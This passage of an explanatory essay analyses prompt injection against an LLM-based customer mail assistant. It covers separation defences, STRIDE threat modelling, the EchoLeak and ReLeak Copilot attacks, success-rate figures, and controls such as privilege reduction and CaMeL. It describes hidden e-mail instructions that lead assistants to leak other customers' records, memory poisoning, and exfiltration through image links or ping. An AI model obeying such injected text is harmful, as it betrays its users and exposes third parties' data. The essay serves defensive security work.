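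The method trains only 18,432 parameters in gpt-oss-20b, while ASIDE trains all of the roughly 21 billion, and the model keeps nearly all its ordinary abilities. The strongest trained attacker model succeeded in 10% of attempts with the gates and 97% without. However, when asked to summarise e-mails and flag any injected instructions, the model flagged only 3% of the injections with the gates, compared with 11% without. If a mail assistant ignores an attack without reporting it, the company may not know that someone is trying to attack it.

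Penman's overlays are small add-on networks that alter the model's internal state at the tokens the application has marked as untrusted, without changing the model's own weights. On Qwen3.5-9B, they raised separation from 24.3% to 98.8% and left utility at 93.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached about the same separation, but utility dropped to between 64% and 80%. Separation therefore doesn't require the loss of utility that Zverev and colleagues saw in 2025. The 98.8% somewhat overstates the method's performance, since Penman's training examples resemble SEP's items. On TensorTrust, a collection of human-written attacks that don't resemble the training data, hijacking fell from 35.3% to 6.4%.

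Penman compares the overlay to the NX bit, a hardware flag that stops a processor from executing anything in a region of memory marked as data. The comparison holds for the mark, which no e-mail can add or remove, but not for its effect. The processor cannot run marked bytes, whereas the language model has only learned not to act on marked text. An attacker with access to the model's weights got past the overlay on 72% of 50 test items, and on 14% after Penman did further training against such attacks.

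### The inseparability theorem

Some researchers think training can never close the remaining gap. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a proof of this for models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same network.

The argument begins with a proposed property of secure models, called Semantic-Faithful Control. It requires a model to make the same control decisions for two pieces of untrusted text that mean the same but differ in form, such as a request in plain English and the same request in a character code. Control decisions are the ones that matter for security: whether to refuse, which tool to call, and what to write to memory. The property still allows the content of an e-mail to influence these decisions.

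The proof then asks how well anything inside the network could tell where a token came from. Let TV be the total variation distance between the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one event. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. When trusted and untrusted cases are equally common, the best possible guesser still makes errors at the rate

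½(1 − TV)

If the network's state lands in region A for 95% of trusted tokens and 5% of untrusted ones, and in region B otherwise, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The best guess is "trusted" in region A and "untrusted" in region B, which is wrong ½(1 − 0.90) = 5% of the time. The error is zero only if TV is 1. TV must be below 1 for the embeddings, because instructions and data share words such as "the" and "send", and a shared word has the same embedding in both.

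Pant and colleagues point out that untrusted text is part of the calculation that produces control decisions. Attention gives the text some weight, and a model that gave it none couldn't answer a question about it.

The last part of the argument is that anyone can rephrase a request, translate it, misspell it or add meaningless characters, in more ways than any training set could hold. Training can correct a model's behaviour on the versions in that set, but nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat an unseen version in the same way. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared network can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

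### How much the theorem excludes

The conclusion is believable but narrower than "prompt injection is unsolvable", and parts of the argument are not rigorous enough for a proof.

Trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary, so their representations overlap at the embeddings. This doesn't guarantee overlap at later layers, where the surrounding text has changed every representation. Control decisions depend on those later layers, and Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists there. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B of maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between samples, which was 0.61 at the embeddings, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer they measured. But two distributions can be close on this measure without overlapping at all, so the measurements can't show whether they overlap. The assumption is probably still true of ordinary models,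 because the style of a text strongly affected the role that Ye and colleagues' probes assigned to it.

The final step of Pant and colleagues' argument also contains an error. They show that correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new one, but then conclude that the model fails on the new one, which doesn't follow. Training on a finite set of sums doesn't guarantee that a model will add two new numbers correctly either, yet it may still do so. Their argument therefore supports only the claim that correct behaviour on new examples isn't guaranteed.

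A bigger difficulty for the mail assistant is that Semantic-Faithful Control is not the same as resisting injected commands. An assistant that reveals other customers' addresses to every stranger who asks, in whatever wording or code, has the property perfectly because it treats equivalent requests identically. An assistant that never reveals an address, but is very slightly more likely to give a formal refusal when the request contains odd characters, violates the property and is far safer. The property does help in one important case, where an attacker disguises a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

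The paper's experiment illustrates the gap. Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Neither model obeyed, but the injected text changed the length and framing of their refusals. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly violate their property, since the models still refused. They take it as evidence that untrusted text reaches the relevant part of the calculation, which few people would have doubted.

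The theorem also doesn't give a failure rate. It applies equally to a model that fails on half of all attacks and to one that fails on one in a billion. Pant and colleagues say that defences differ in practice and that only perfect prevention is impossible. The theorem can't help a company decide which of two models is safer, but it does give the company a reason to distrust a vendor who promises that training has eliminated the problem.

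The theorem does not cover models with separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, models whose attention cannot carry untrusted text into control decisions, or systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. ASIDE seems to fall short of the separation that Pant and colleagues have in mind, although they count it as an early example. It makes a token's origin certain at the first layer, which removes the guessing error there. But the rotated tokens still pass through the same attention and influence the tool call, and the model still has to learn from finitely many examples how to treat them. Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE had a separation score of 83.1%, which means it carried out about one in six of the probes placed in the data, counting only those it could answer when they were given as instructions.

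### When the user wants the document's instructions followed

So far, "data" has meant text that a model should never act on. This definition suits SEP, whose probes have nothing to do with the task, but some real requests require a model to follow instructions in outside content. Shilov and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to install a software package by following the instructions that come with it. They conclude that strict separation applies only where outside content is purely material to process, such as a web page to summarise.

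This exception is large for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security companies, notes that users often give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to find the rest as it works. Tool descriptions and downloadable skills, which are files that teach an agent a procedure, work only because the agent follows text that the user didn't write. The paper compares this to a web browser loading a script while a page is running. A browser can usually identify which address a script came from and can run it in a frame with restricted rights, but an agent has trouble establishing where an instruction came from and has no dependable way to follow it with reduced rights inside the model.

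The same researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade separation that depends on the model. They base this on the record of past defences, though newer methods have at least made evasion harder. They also point out that, even if a system can separate instructions from data, something still has to decide which of the new instructions are safe to follow.

Methods that mark data leave the application to decide which text is instructions and which is data. ASIDE assumes that the designers have fixed each token's role in advance, which is reasonable for a program that only summarises mail. Peng and colleagues say that their training can't protect an agent that must work out from context which parts of its input are trusted instructions.

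The mail assistant is in that position. Suppose a customer's e-mail asks for a new delivery address on the customer's own order and for another customer's home address, and the employee tells the assistant to deal with the message. Both requests are instructions, and both would carry the same mark. If the assistant refused to act on marked text, it would ignore the change of address, which the employee wanted done. If it treated the employee's request as permission to do whatever the e-mail asks, it would give away the other customer's address. The requests differ in whose order and whose address they concern, which the shop's web page would settle by checking the customer's login against the order.

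## What STRIDE catches and misses in the mail assistant

A company that wants a mail assistant now has to build it on a model that may follow instructions in a stranger's email. Suppose the company's security team knows STRIDE well but has never worked with language models. The team goes through the assistant's diagram element by element, as the shop did with its web page.

### The 55 entries

The per-element table produces this work list:

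| Kind of element | In the mail assistant | Threats for each | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Employee, correspondent | 2 (S, R) | 4 |
| Process | Application, model, tool runner | 6 (all) | 18 |
| Data store | Mailbox, customer records | 3 (T, I, D) | 6 |
| Data flow | Flows 1 to 9 | 3 (T, I, D) | 27 |
| Total | 16 elements | | 55 |

Neither store is a log, so neither gets the extra R. The team will notice the missing log when it considers repudiation at the tool runner, because nothing in the diagram records the runner's tool calls. The simplest remedy is for the runner to record them itself. A separate log and the flow to it would add seven entries to the list.

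Many of the other entries also lead to threats worth fixing. Somebody could forge a customer's address and ask where that customer's parcel is (spoofing, correspondent), so the company checks that incoming mail comes from the domain it names. If the model runs on another firm's servers, the context carries customer records outside the company (information disclosure, flow 4), so the company encrypts the connection and agrees with the provider on what it may keep. Somebody could send thousands of long messages and make the company pay to process them all (denial of service, model), so the application limits how many it accepts from one sender. Nothing in the diagram flows back into the customer records, so the tool runner doesn't need permission to change them (tampering, customer records). If the tool runner pastes a name from a tool call into a database query, SQL injection becomes possible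 again, this time with the model writing the input (elevation of privilege, tool runner). A parameterised query fixes this, as it did for the shop.

Real agents have faults of this ordinary kind too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for the user to click before it ran one of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked that the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and get the assistant to read the user's mail and calendar. This is spoofing, because the extension poses as the user. A team that asked who could pose as the user would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

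### One e-mail against six categories

Suppose a real customer sends the e-mail with the extra paragraph from their own address. The employee tells the assistant to deal with the message. The assistant looks up other customers' records, mails them to the sender and reports that it has answered.

This correspondent isn't spoofing anybody, so a check on the sender's signature correctly succeeds. The injected text could be said to spoof the employee, since it passes for an instruction from them, and Ye and colleagues' role probes suggest that something like this happens inside some models. But authentication establishes who sent a message, and there is no equivalent check for a paragraph in the middle of the context.

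Nobody tampers with the e-mail either, so a hash computed when the customer sends it matches one computed in the mailbox. *Threat Trees*, an appendix to Shostack's textbook (2014), breaks each STRIDE threat down into ways of carrying it out. Under tampering with a data flow, it lists "upstream insertion", in which the attacker leaves the flow alone and gets the component at one end to insert the data. That describes the tool call in flow 5 rather well. Shostack recommends validating input wherever somebody could insert a message, and output wherever the system sends one. Input validation doesn't help much here, because a request for another customer's address is as well formed as a request for a delivery date. Checking the outgoing reply for other customers' details is more promising, though a model can express the same details in many ways.

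The log of tool calls addresses repudiation in the usual sense, because it shows what the assistant looked up and sent, and the mailbox still holds the customer's e-mail. But the log doesn't show who wanted the records. The assistant fetched them while working on the employee's request, and the employee can truthfully say that they never asked for them. If the company also keeps the full context of each response, an investigator can probably work out what happened, but only after the records have been sent.

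Denial of service doesn't apply. The assistant answers promptly and every other customer gets a reply.

Information disclosure describes the harm exactly, because the records reach someone with no right to see them. The usual controls for this category don't prevent it. Access control lets the tool runner read customer records because the assistant's job requires it, and encryption would only protect the stolen records on their way to the attacker. Shostack's tree for information disclosure has an entry called "use other consumers", which means getting another program that can read the data to read it for you, as in Hardy's confused deputy. The remedy is for developers to avoid writing programs that open arbitrary files and pass on their contents. That is good advice for most programs, but the mail assistant exists to look things up and pass them on, so the team would still have to work out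 which records a given e-mail justifies opening.

Of the STRIDE categories, elevation of privilege comes closest to describing the cause. The attack resembles the classic example in Microsoft's 2007 chart, a remote internet user who gets to run commands. The correspondent could not look up customers before, but can now do so by writing to the company's software in English. Shostack's tree also includes input that alters a program's control flow, although his examples are memory errors such as overflows.

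The usual control for elevation of privilege is an authorisation check. When the tool runner receives the call for another customer's record, it checks whether the assistant may read that record on behalf of this employee. The check passes because the employee may read all customer records. The tool runner then checks whether the assistant may write to this correspondent, and that check also passes because the assistant is meant to reply to mail. Neither check has a bug, but both test the employee's rights, and nothing in the tool call shows that the request came from the correspondent.

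STRIDE correctly identifies the effect of this attack as a loss of confidentiality, but it only partly identifies the cause. "Elevation of privilege" covers the fact that an outsider gained an ability, but not that the model followed text it was only meant to read. STRIDE also doesn't supply a control that stops the attack on the system as drawn. The closest is the rule that a component should have no more rights than it needs, which limits how many records the assistant can reach and leak.

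### EchoLeak and ReLeak

Researchers have carried out attacks much like this one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and other office programs that has access to a company's mail, chats and files. In June 2025, Aim Security reported a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, attackers could get Copilot to send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* adds that Copilot follows strict permission rules, and that EchoLeak got around them by influencing how Copilot interpreted what it read, which is also how the mail assistant's authorisation checks fail.

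On 3 December 2026 a team at Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), an e-mail sits unopened in the inbox until the user asks Copilot for something legitimate. Copilot then retrieves the e-mail along with other material and follows the text hidden in it, and confidential data goes to the attacker's server. Depending on the attack, the data gets out through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

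The two cases are very similar, although Microsoft had more than a year between them to improve its defences. By 2026 Copilot had protections against prompt injection, but all three attacks got past them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed a similar flaw a year earlier. Cato sells security products, so it has some interest in saying this, but ReLeak wasn't the only recurrence. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported another data-theft flaw in June 2026 that required a single click.

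STRIDE could have helped identify the routes by which data can leave. If Copilot can load an image from an outside server, that is a data flow across a trust boundary, and a team that draws it will ask what could leak through it. Teams easily forget to draw such flows because displaying a picture doesn't seem like sending data. But closing one route doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the next e-mail, and the mail assistant has to keep flow 8 open to answer customers.

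Cato knows of no real attacks that used ReLeak, and the other reports describe it as research, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presents it as a hackers' campaign against victims. Criminals are trying the general method, however. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

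### Five letters for one attack

Microsoft's official title for EchoLeak, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", describes its effect. The description in the official record, which the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, gives the cause as "AI command injection". Two later Copilot flaws have the same title and also have a form of command injection as their listed cause (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025; STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-26133*, 2026).

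Other analysts have classified prompt injection differently. The security company Sophos published an early STRIDE analysis of AI systems. Its table puts prompt injection under spoofing and tampering, but its text puts it under spoofing and information disclosure. An undated training page, Lilly Tech Systems' *STRIDE for AI Systems*, puts it under elevation of privilege. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences, then applies STRIDE to several kinds of system. It lists four threats for an agent that reads a malicious e-mail and carries out the instruction hidden in it: tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It lists only the first three for an application that retrieves a malicious web page. Together, the three analyses use every STRIDE category except repudiation.

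They disagree because the letters mostly describe effects, and an injected instruction can have any effect that the model's tools allow. The mail assistant leaks records because it can read records and send mail. The same weakness would allow tampering if the assistant could edit the records, and spoofing if it could write to colleagues in the employee's name. Larry Osterman warned in his 2007 post for Microsoft that the categories are only rough classes of threats and do not classify vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is closer to a vulnerability, so it does not fit neatly into any of the six.

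The choice of STRIDE category affects what the company spends money on here, though it made no difference to the remedy in Hernan and colleagues' sales example. A team that files the attack under spoofing will buy better sender authentication, which won't stop an attacker who is a genuine customer. If the team files it under tampering, it will add signatures and integrity checks, which won't stop the attack because the e-mail is intact. Information disclosure leads to encryption and tighter access rules. The access rules help if they take rights away from the assistant, but not if they only keep out people who had no access anyway. Elevation of privilege leads to permission checks, which the attack passes, and to cutting the assistant's rights, which is the most useful of the remedies. Moia and colleagues' recommendations depend little on the category, since four of the six defences they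 list for the malicious e-mail also appear among the five for the malicious web page.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for EchoLeak, classifies the weakness as command injection. According to yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the official record switched to the broader class "injection" in February 2026. The full name of that class refers to a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text that another component will use. In SQL, the quotation mark is such an element, and a programmer can neutralise it. An e-mail can give a language model instructions in an ordinary sentence, without any special elements.

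### A boundary that the text crosses once

The customer's e-mail crosses the trust boundary in flow 1. Microsoft's guidance is to validate data at that point, and the company's mail filter does so, checking for malware and forged senders and finding neither. The e-mail then moves from the mailbox to the application and from there to the model, all on the trusted side. The model sends the harmful tool call to the tool runner in flow 5, also on the trusted side. A reviewer who concentrates on boundary crossings will examine flows 1 and 8 closely and hardly look at flow 5.

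This was a reasonable way to work with the shop's web page, where the customer's text could do nothing more once it was inside. In the mail assistant, the text can still influence what the system does several steps after it enters. Each flow carries the kind of content it was designed for, whether messages, context, tool calls or customer details, so a method that examines one element at a time can find nothing wrong with any of them. TechRepublic quotes the EchoLeak researchers, who describe the problem in terms of rights: an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

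Microsoft and NIST, the US standards institute, disagreed on whether EchoLeak crossed a boundary. The standard scoring system for vulnerabilities includes an item called scope, which is marked as changed when a flaw in one component does damage in another under a different security authority. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 with scope changed, while NIST scored it 7.5 with scope unchanged. GCVE's copy of the record lists both scores. Microsoft also marked scope as changed for the October 2025 flaw and unchanged for the March 2026 flaw, although the two flaws may really have differed in this respect.

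The team could instead put the model on the untrusted side of the boundary, so that flows 4 and 5 both cross it. The work list would still have 55 entries, because the letters depend only on the kind of element. But the team would now have to ask what the tool runner should do with a tool call that an outsider may have shaped, and the employee's rights would no longer look like the correct ones to check.

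nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security company NCC Group, argued for this view of models. Designers should treat a language model that handles untrusted data as a potential attacker, and give it access to nothing that they wouldn't give an attacker. In the mail assistant, this could mean that the assistant has only the customer's rights while it works on a customer's e-mail. The application fetched the e-mail, so ordinary code can pass the customer's identity to the tool runner without involving the model. The tool runner then refuses to look up anyone else, whatever the model produces.

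The usual control for elevation of privilege does stop this attack if the team checks the permissions of the customer making the request. It also blocks some legitimate requests, such as a customer's question about a present that a relative ordered for them. The model can still give the customer a wrong answer about their own order.

### Whether the fault lies in STRIDE

Defenders of STRIDE can say that its purpose is to help people find threats, and that sorting them afterwards matters much less. Shostack takes this position in *Threat Trees*, where he writes that once a team is weighing the drawbacks of different remedies, threat modelling "has done its job". STRIDE does well by that standard. Three entries in his trees fit the attack on the mail assistant, even though he published them in 2014, years before companies connected language models to their mailboxes. An analyst who knows that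 models can follow instructions in the text they process would probably find the attack within minutes of considering elevation of privilege at the model.

That answers a good part of the criticism, but it relies on what the analyst already knows. The team in this example has never worked with language models. At the same entry, it will ask whether strange input can crash the model or corrupt its memory, find that the model accepts any text without trouble, and move on. Shostack ends every tree with an entry called "other", which he admits makes the tree technically complete, and he advises that mainly security experts should spend much time on it. If only people who already know about prompt injection can find it with STRIDE, the list has lost much of its value as a procedure for non-experts.

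STRIDE was also meant at least partly for classifying threats. Osterman called it a classification mechanism, though not a rigorous one, and in another post for Microsoft he described the six as categories for collecting threats. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, which introduces his separate checklist for language models, Shostack says that generative AI behaves in ways that traditional threat models "weren't designed to catch". He is promoting a new method, but he has also taught STRIDE for many years and has little reason to criticize it unfairly.

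*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, offers a different defence, which is that the problem is the diagram. It argues that AI breaks the assumption that the parts of a system have fixed roles but leaves STRIDE itself intact. It also says that STRIDE "breaks down" for agents, so its position isn't entirely consistent. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and one part of the system may have reason to trust it while another doesn't. Some organisations therefore start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

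Bishop Fox illustrates this with an agent that books flights. In the simplest version, the agent only passes an employee's requests to an internal database. STRIDE is enough for that version because an ordinary program in the agent's place would face almost the same threats. In a later version, the agent also contacts airlines, and an airline's response can contain text that leads the agent to skip the company's approval steps. The important difference is that an outsider can now write text the agent will read. The simple version would have the same problem if suppliers could edit their own entries in the database.

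The argument about roles is mostly right, but the trouble comes from the model's role as a trusted component working for one person, not from how many roles it has. A process already gets all six STRIDE categories, so also calling the model a store or an outside party adds nothing to the 55 entries. Within a single task, the model may produce one tool call because the employee wanted it and the next because the correspondent did. No single position on the diagram is correct for both calls, so the team has to choose the more cautious one, as nccdavid recommends.

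Redrawing the diagram leaves one problem unsolved. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, STRIDE assumes that software is deterministic and that an attack results in the loss of a security property. The attack on the mail assistant does breach confidentiality, but the assistant is not deterministic, which limits what the team can conclude from a test. Suppose the team sends the assistant the harmful e-mail 20 times and it ignores the hidden text every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% for that one e-mail, and it is weak evidence about other wordings. The shop could cross SQL injection off its list after changing a query, but if the mail assistant's team relies on the model to ignore hidden text, it can only estimate how often the attack will succeed.

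## Ranking threats and choosing controls when the flaw remains

To estimate how often an injected instruction will succeed, the mail assistant's team can start from figures that model developers publish. OpenAI reported two in its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra (the testing report published with the model). In OpenAI's own tests, 0.21% of indirect prompt injections succeeded. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate was 8.5%.

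The first figure is an average over single queries, while the second is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. The attacks also differed, so nobody can calculate one figure from the other. The second kind of figure is more useful to a company that any stranger can e-mail as often as they like.

### How repeated attempts add up

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

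1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 15, this comes to 14%. At the 0.21% rate from OpenAI's own tests, an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success. Sending 1,000 e-mails, which costs almost nothing, would raise the chance to 88%.

Measured success rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

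The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and the attack works half the time in one of them and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 54% after 15 attempts. The actual average would be about 10%, because the attacker almost certainly succeeds in the one weak scenario but still fails in the other nine. A retry resamples the model's output but doesn't change the model's training or the layout of the task.

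This also lets us work backwards from GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%. Fifteen independent attempts would produce that figure if each had a 0.6% chance of success. If the chance varied between scenarios, the same average would produce a lower figure over 15 attempts, so the average for one attempt on Gray Swan's set was probably at least 0.6%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 27.0% on the same set implies at least 2.1% for one attempt.

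For the mail assistant's team, the spread between scenarios matters more than the average. Claude Opus 4.6 failed often with a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. If a company's assistant resembles the weak scenario in the invented test, the results from the other nine are of little use to it. The published average doesn't show which scenario an assistant resembles, so the team has to attack its own assistant, with its own tools connected, to find out.

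Some published rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, the average is about 0.8 successes per scenario. That average could come from one success in most scenarios or from success on every attempt in about one scenario in 240, and a company would want to know which.

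### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

Gray Swan collected its 1,810 attacks in the first months of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Nobody adjusted them to that model's weaknesses, which a real attacker would do. Adjusting attacks can matter a lot, since the defence that Peng and colleagues tested stopped most fixed attacks but hardly any from an attacker model trained against it.

OpenAI's internal evaluation has a related weakness, because it uses GPT-Red, the same automated attacker that the company trains its models against. This training should make the models better at resisting GPT-Red, so the 0.21% probably understates how often a different attacker would succeed. The higher rate on Gray Swan's attacks is consistent with this, although the 15 attempts also account for part of the difference.

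Results also vary by test and by model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, yet its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure for another model in the GPT-6 family. If the test was the same, indirect attacks worked on GPT-6 Sol about fourteen times as often as on Astra, so a company that switches models to save money may change its risk by that much.

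A newer version of a model isn't necessarily safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found regressions in these models' resistance to jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to give forbidden help, and adjusted what the models refuse. Jailbreaks are not prompt injection, but the example is a good reason for the team to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

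The probability that a company will suffer a breach also depends on how many people attack it, how often they try, and what the assistant can do for them if they succeed, so none of these percentages is that probability.

### Ranking by impact

STRIDE produced 55 unranked entries for the mail assistant. The traditional ranking multiplies each threat's impact by its likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises against this for AI systems at massive scale. It recommends setting priority by impact alone and using likelihood to shape the response. A person may review a severe failure that happens rarely, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

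Microsoft argues that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. That's true, but multiplying still gives the right answer if the team includes the number of interactions, which would be billions a day for that product. The mistake is to use only the rate for one interaction. If the mail assistant handles 200,000 messages a year, a failure that happens once in a million messages will occur about once in five years.

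A better reason to start from impact is that the team can establish it. The team can see from the list of tools that a fooled assistant could read every customer record and mail it out. Likelihood is harder to establish because it depends on how many attacks outsiders send. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an attack, which makes 20 attacks a year. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 4%. If one persistent person sends 1,000 attacks instead, the chance is about 88%. The model is the same in both cases, and the company can't know in advance how many attacks it will receive.

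However, ranking by impact alone doesn't help a team with one engineer and one month decide what to work on first. A stranger's e-mail and a dishonest employee at the firm that runs the model could both expose the customer records, so the two threats have the same impact and would tie for first place. The engineer should work on the e-mail first because that attack is more likely. Anybody with an e-mail account can attempt it, whereas the other requires a particular job and exposes the culprit to dismissal and prosecution. The time needed to build each control matters too, since one that takes an afternoon may deserve to go ahead of one that takes the whole month.

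Microsoft's advice works best as a rule about which threats a team may dismiss. Every threat with a severe impact needs an explicit response, however unlikely it is, and the team can use likelihood and cost to decide which response to build first. Microsoft comes close to saying this when it warns that "low likelihood" is not a stopping point.

Under Microsoft's rule for responses, a leak from the mail assistant might go to human review because it would be rare and severe. But a reviewer can't get the records back once the reply has left the company, so the review has to happen before the assistant sends anything. Microsoft separately recommends human approval for risky or irreversible actions.

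Microsoft calls the remaining risk an expected property of systems that don't behave the same way every time. It says traditional threat modelling, by contrast, assumes that teams can eliminate risks completely. That is a bit unfair, since Shostack's third question always allowed a team to accept a risk. With prompt injection, however, a team can't avoid accepting some risk as long as the model reads strangers' mail and can act on it.

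### Lowering the assistant's rights to the writer's

Making the model harder to fool lowers p, but a control outside the model can limit the harm even when p is 100%, so the team can rely on it without knowing p. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends designing for that case by having ordinary code check every action before it happens, without assuming anything about how the model behaves.

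The simplest such rule is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. David C passes this rule on from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Giving the mail assistant only the customer's rights, as nccdavid suggested, applies this rule.

The rule gets stricter as more people's text enters the context. If the assistant reads messages from two customers together, it should make a lookup only if both of them would be allowed to make it, which usually means neither customer's records are available. An employee who wants to compare this week's ten angriest complaints, along with each customer's order history, would have to do without the assistant or let it handle the complaints one at a time. A stranger has no rights to any record, so someone who writes from an unfamiliar address to ask about a parcel can get only public information.

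The restriction also has to last as long as the text can influence the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent every conversation to the attacker's server. If the mail assistant could save notes while reading a stranger's e-mail and read them later with full rights, the stranger's instructions could take effect then. Anything the model writes under reduced rights therefore needs to trigger the same reduced rights when the model reads it again.

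Checking who sent an e-mail did nothing against the genuine customer who asked for someone else's address, but it matters more under this rule because the sender's identity now determines which records the tool runner will open. Someone who forges a customer's e-mail address gets that customer's records, so spoofing moves back near the top of the team's list.

### Denying one of three conditions

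For data theft in particular, Willison gives a test that a team can apply to the diagram in a few minutes. An agent is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The mail assistant has all three, in flows 6, 1 and 8. Taking away any one of them prevents the theft, at a different price each time:

- Without private data, the assistant can explain the returns policy but can't tell customers when their orders will arrive.
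- Without untrusted content, it can't read customers' mail, which was the point of having it.
- Without outward communication, it can write a draft that the employee checks and sends.

The third option keeps most of the benefit, but an employee who reviews dozens of drafts a day may approve some without reading them. The application can help by showing whose records each draft uses, so that a second customer's name stands out.

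The software has to enforce the approval, because an instruction telling the model to ask first is subject to the same confusion as any other instruction in its context. OpenAI tested a policy of this kind in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol sent data where it shouldn't from 14.1% to 8.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The model can't skip approval if the tool runner holds each message until the employee clicks a button.

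Cutting off outward communication is difficult. Images and links can carry data out, as they did in ReLeak, and Willison notes that vendors usually respond to an attack by closing the particular route it used. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but made an exception for ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could put secrets in the address given to ping, so that the computer sends them out when it looks up the address. The mail assistant's drafts should therefore appear as plain text, with no images that load automatically.

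A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read problem reports that anyone could write, access private projects, and publish proposed changes that others could see. A company that approves tools one by one should repeat the test on the whole set each time it adds a tool.

The test covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do damage with just untrusted content and that tool, even without private data or an outward channel. Filtering out attacks also doesn't count as removing the untrusted content. Vendors often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can try again.

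### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the e-mail

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), does for agents roughly what a parameterised query does for a database. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code line by line.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to answer the latest customer message with the delivery date of the order it mentions. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

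1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never sees the e-mail. It writes a short program: fetch the message, extract the order number, look up the order, write a reply containing the date, and send it to the person who wrote the message.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the message. It labels the text as coming from the correspondent.
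3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an order number. The interpreter rejects anything that doesn't have the form of an order number, and labels the result as derived from the correspondent's text.
4. The interpreter looks up the order and labels the details with the people allowed to see them, here the company's staff and the customer who placed the order.
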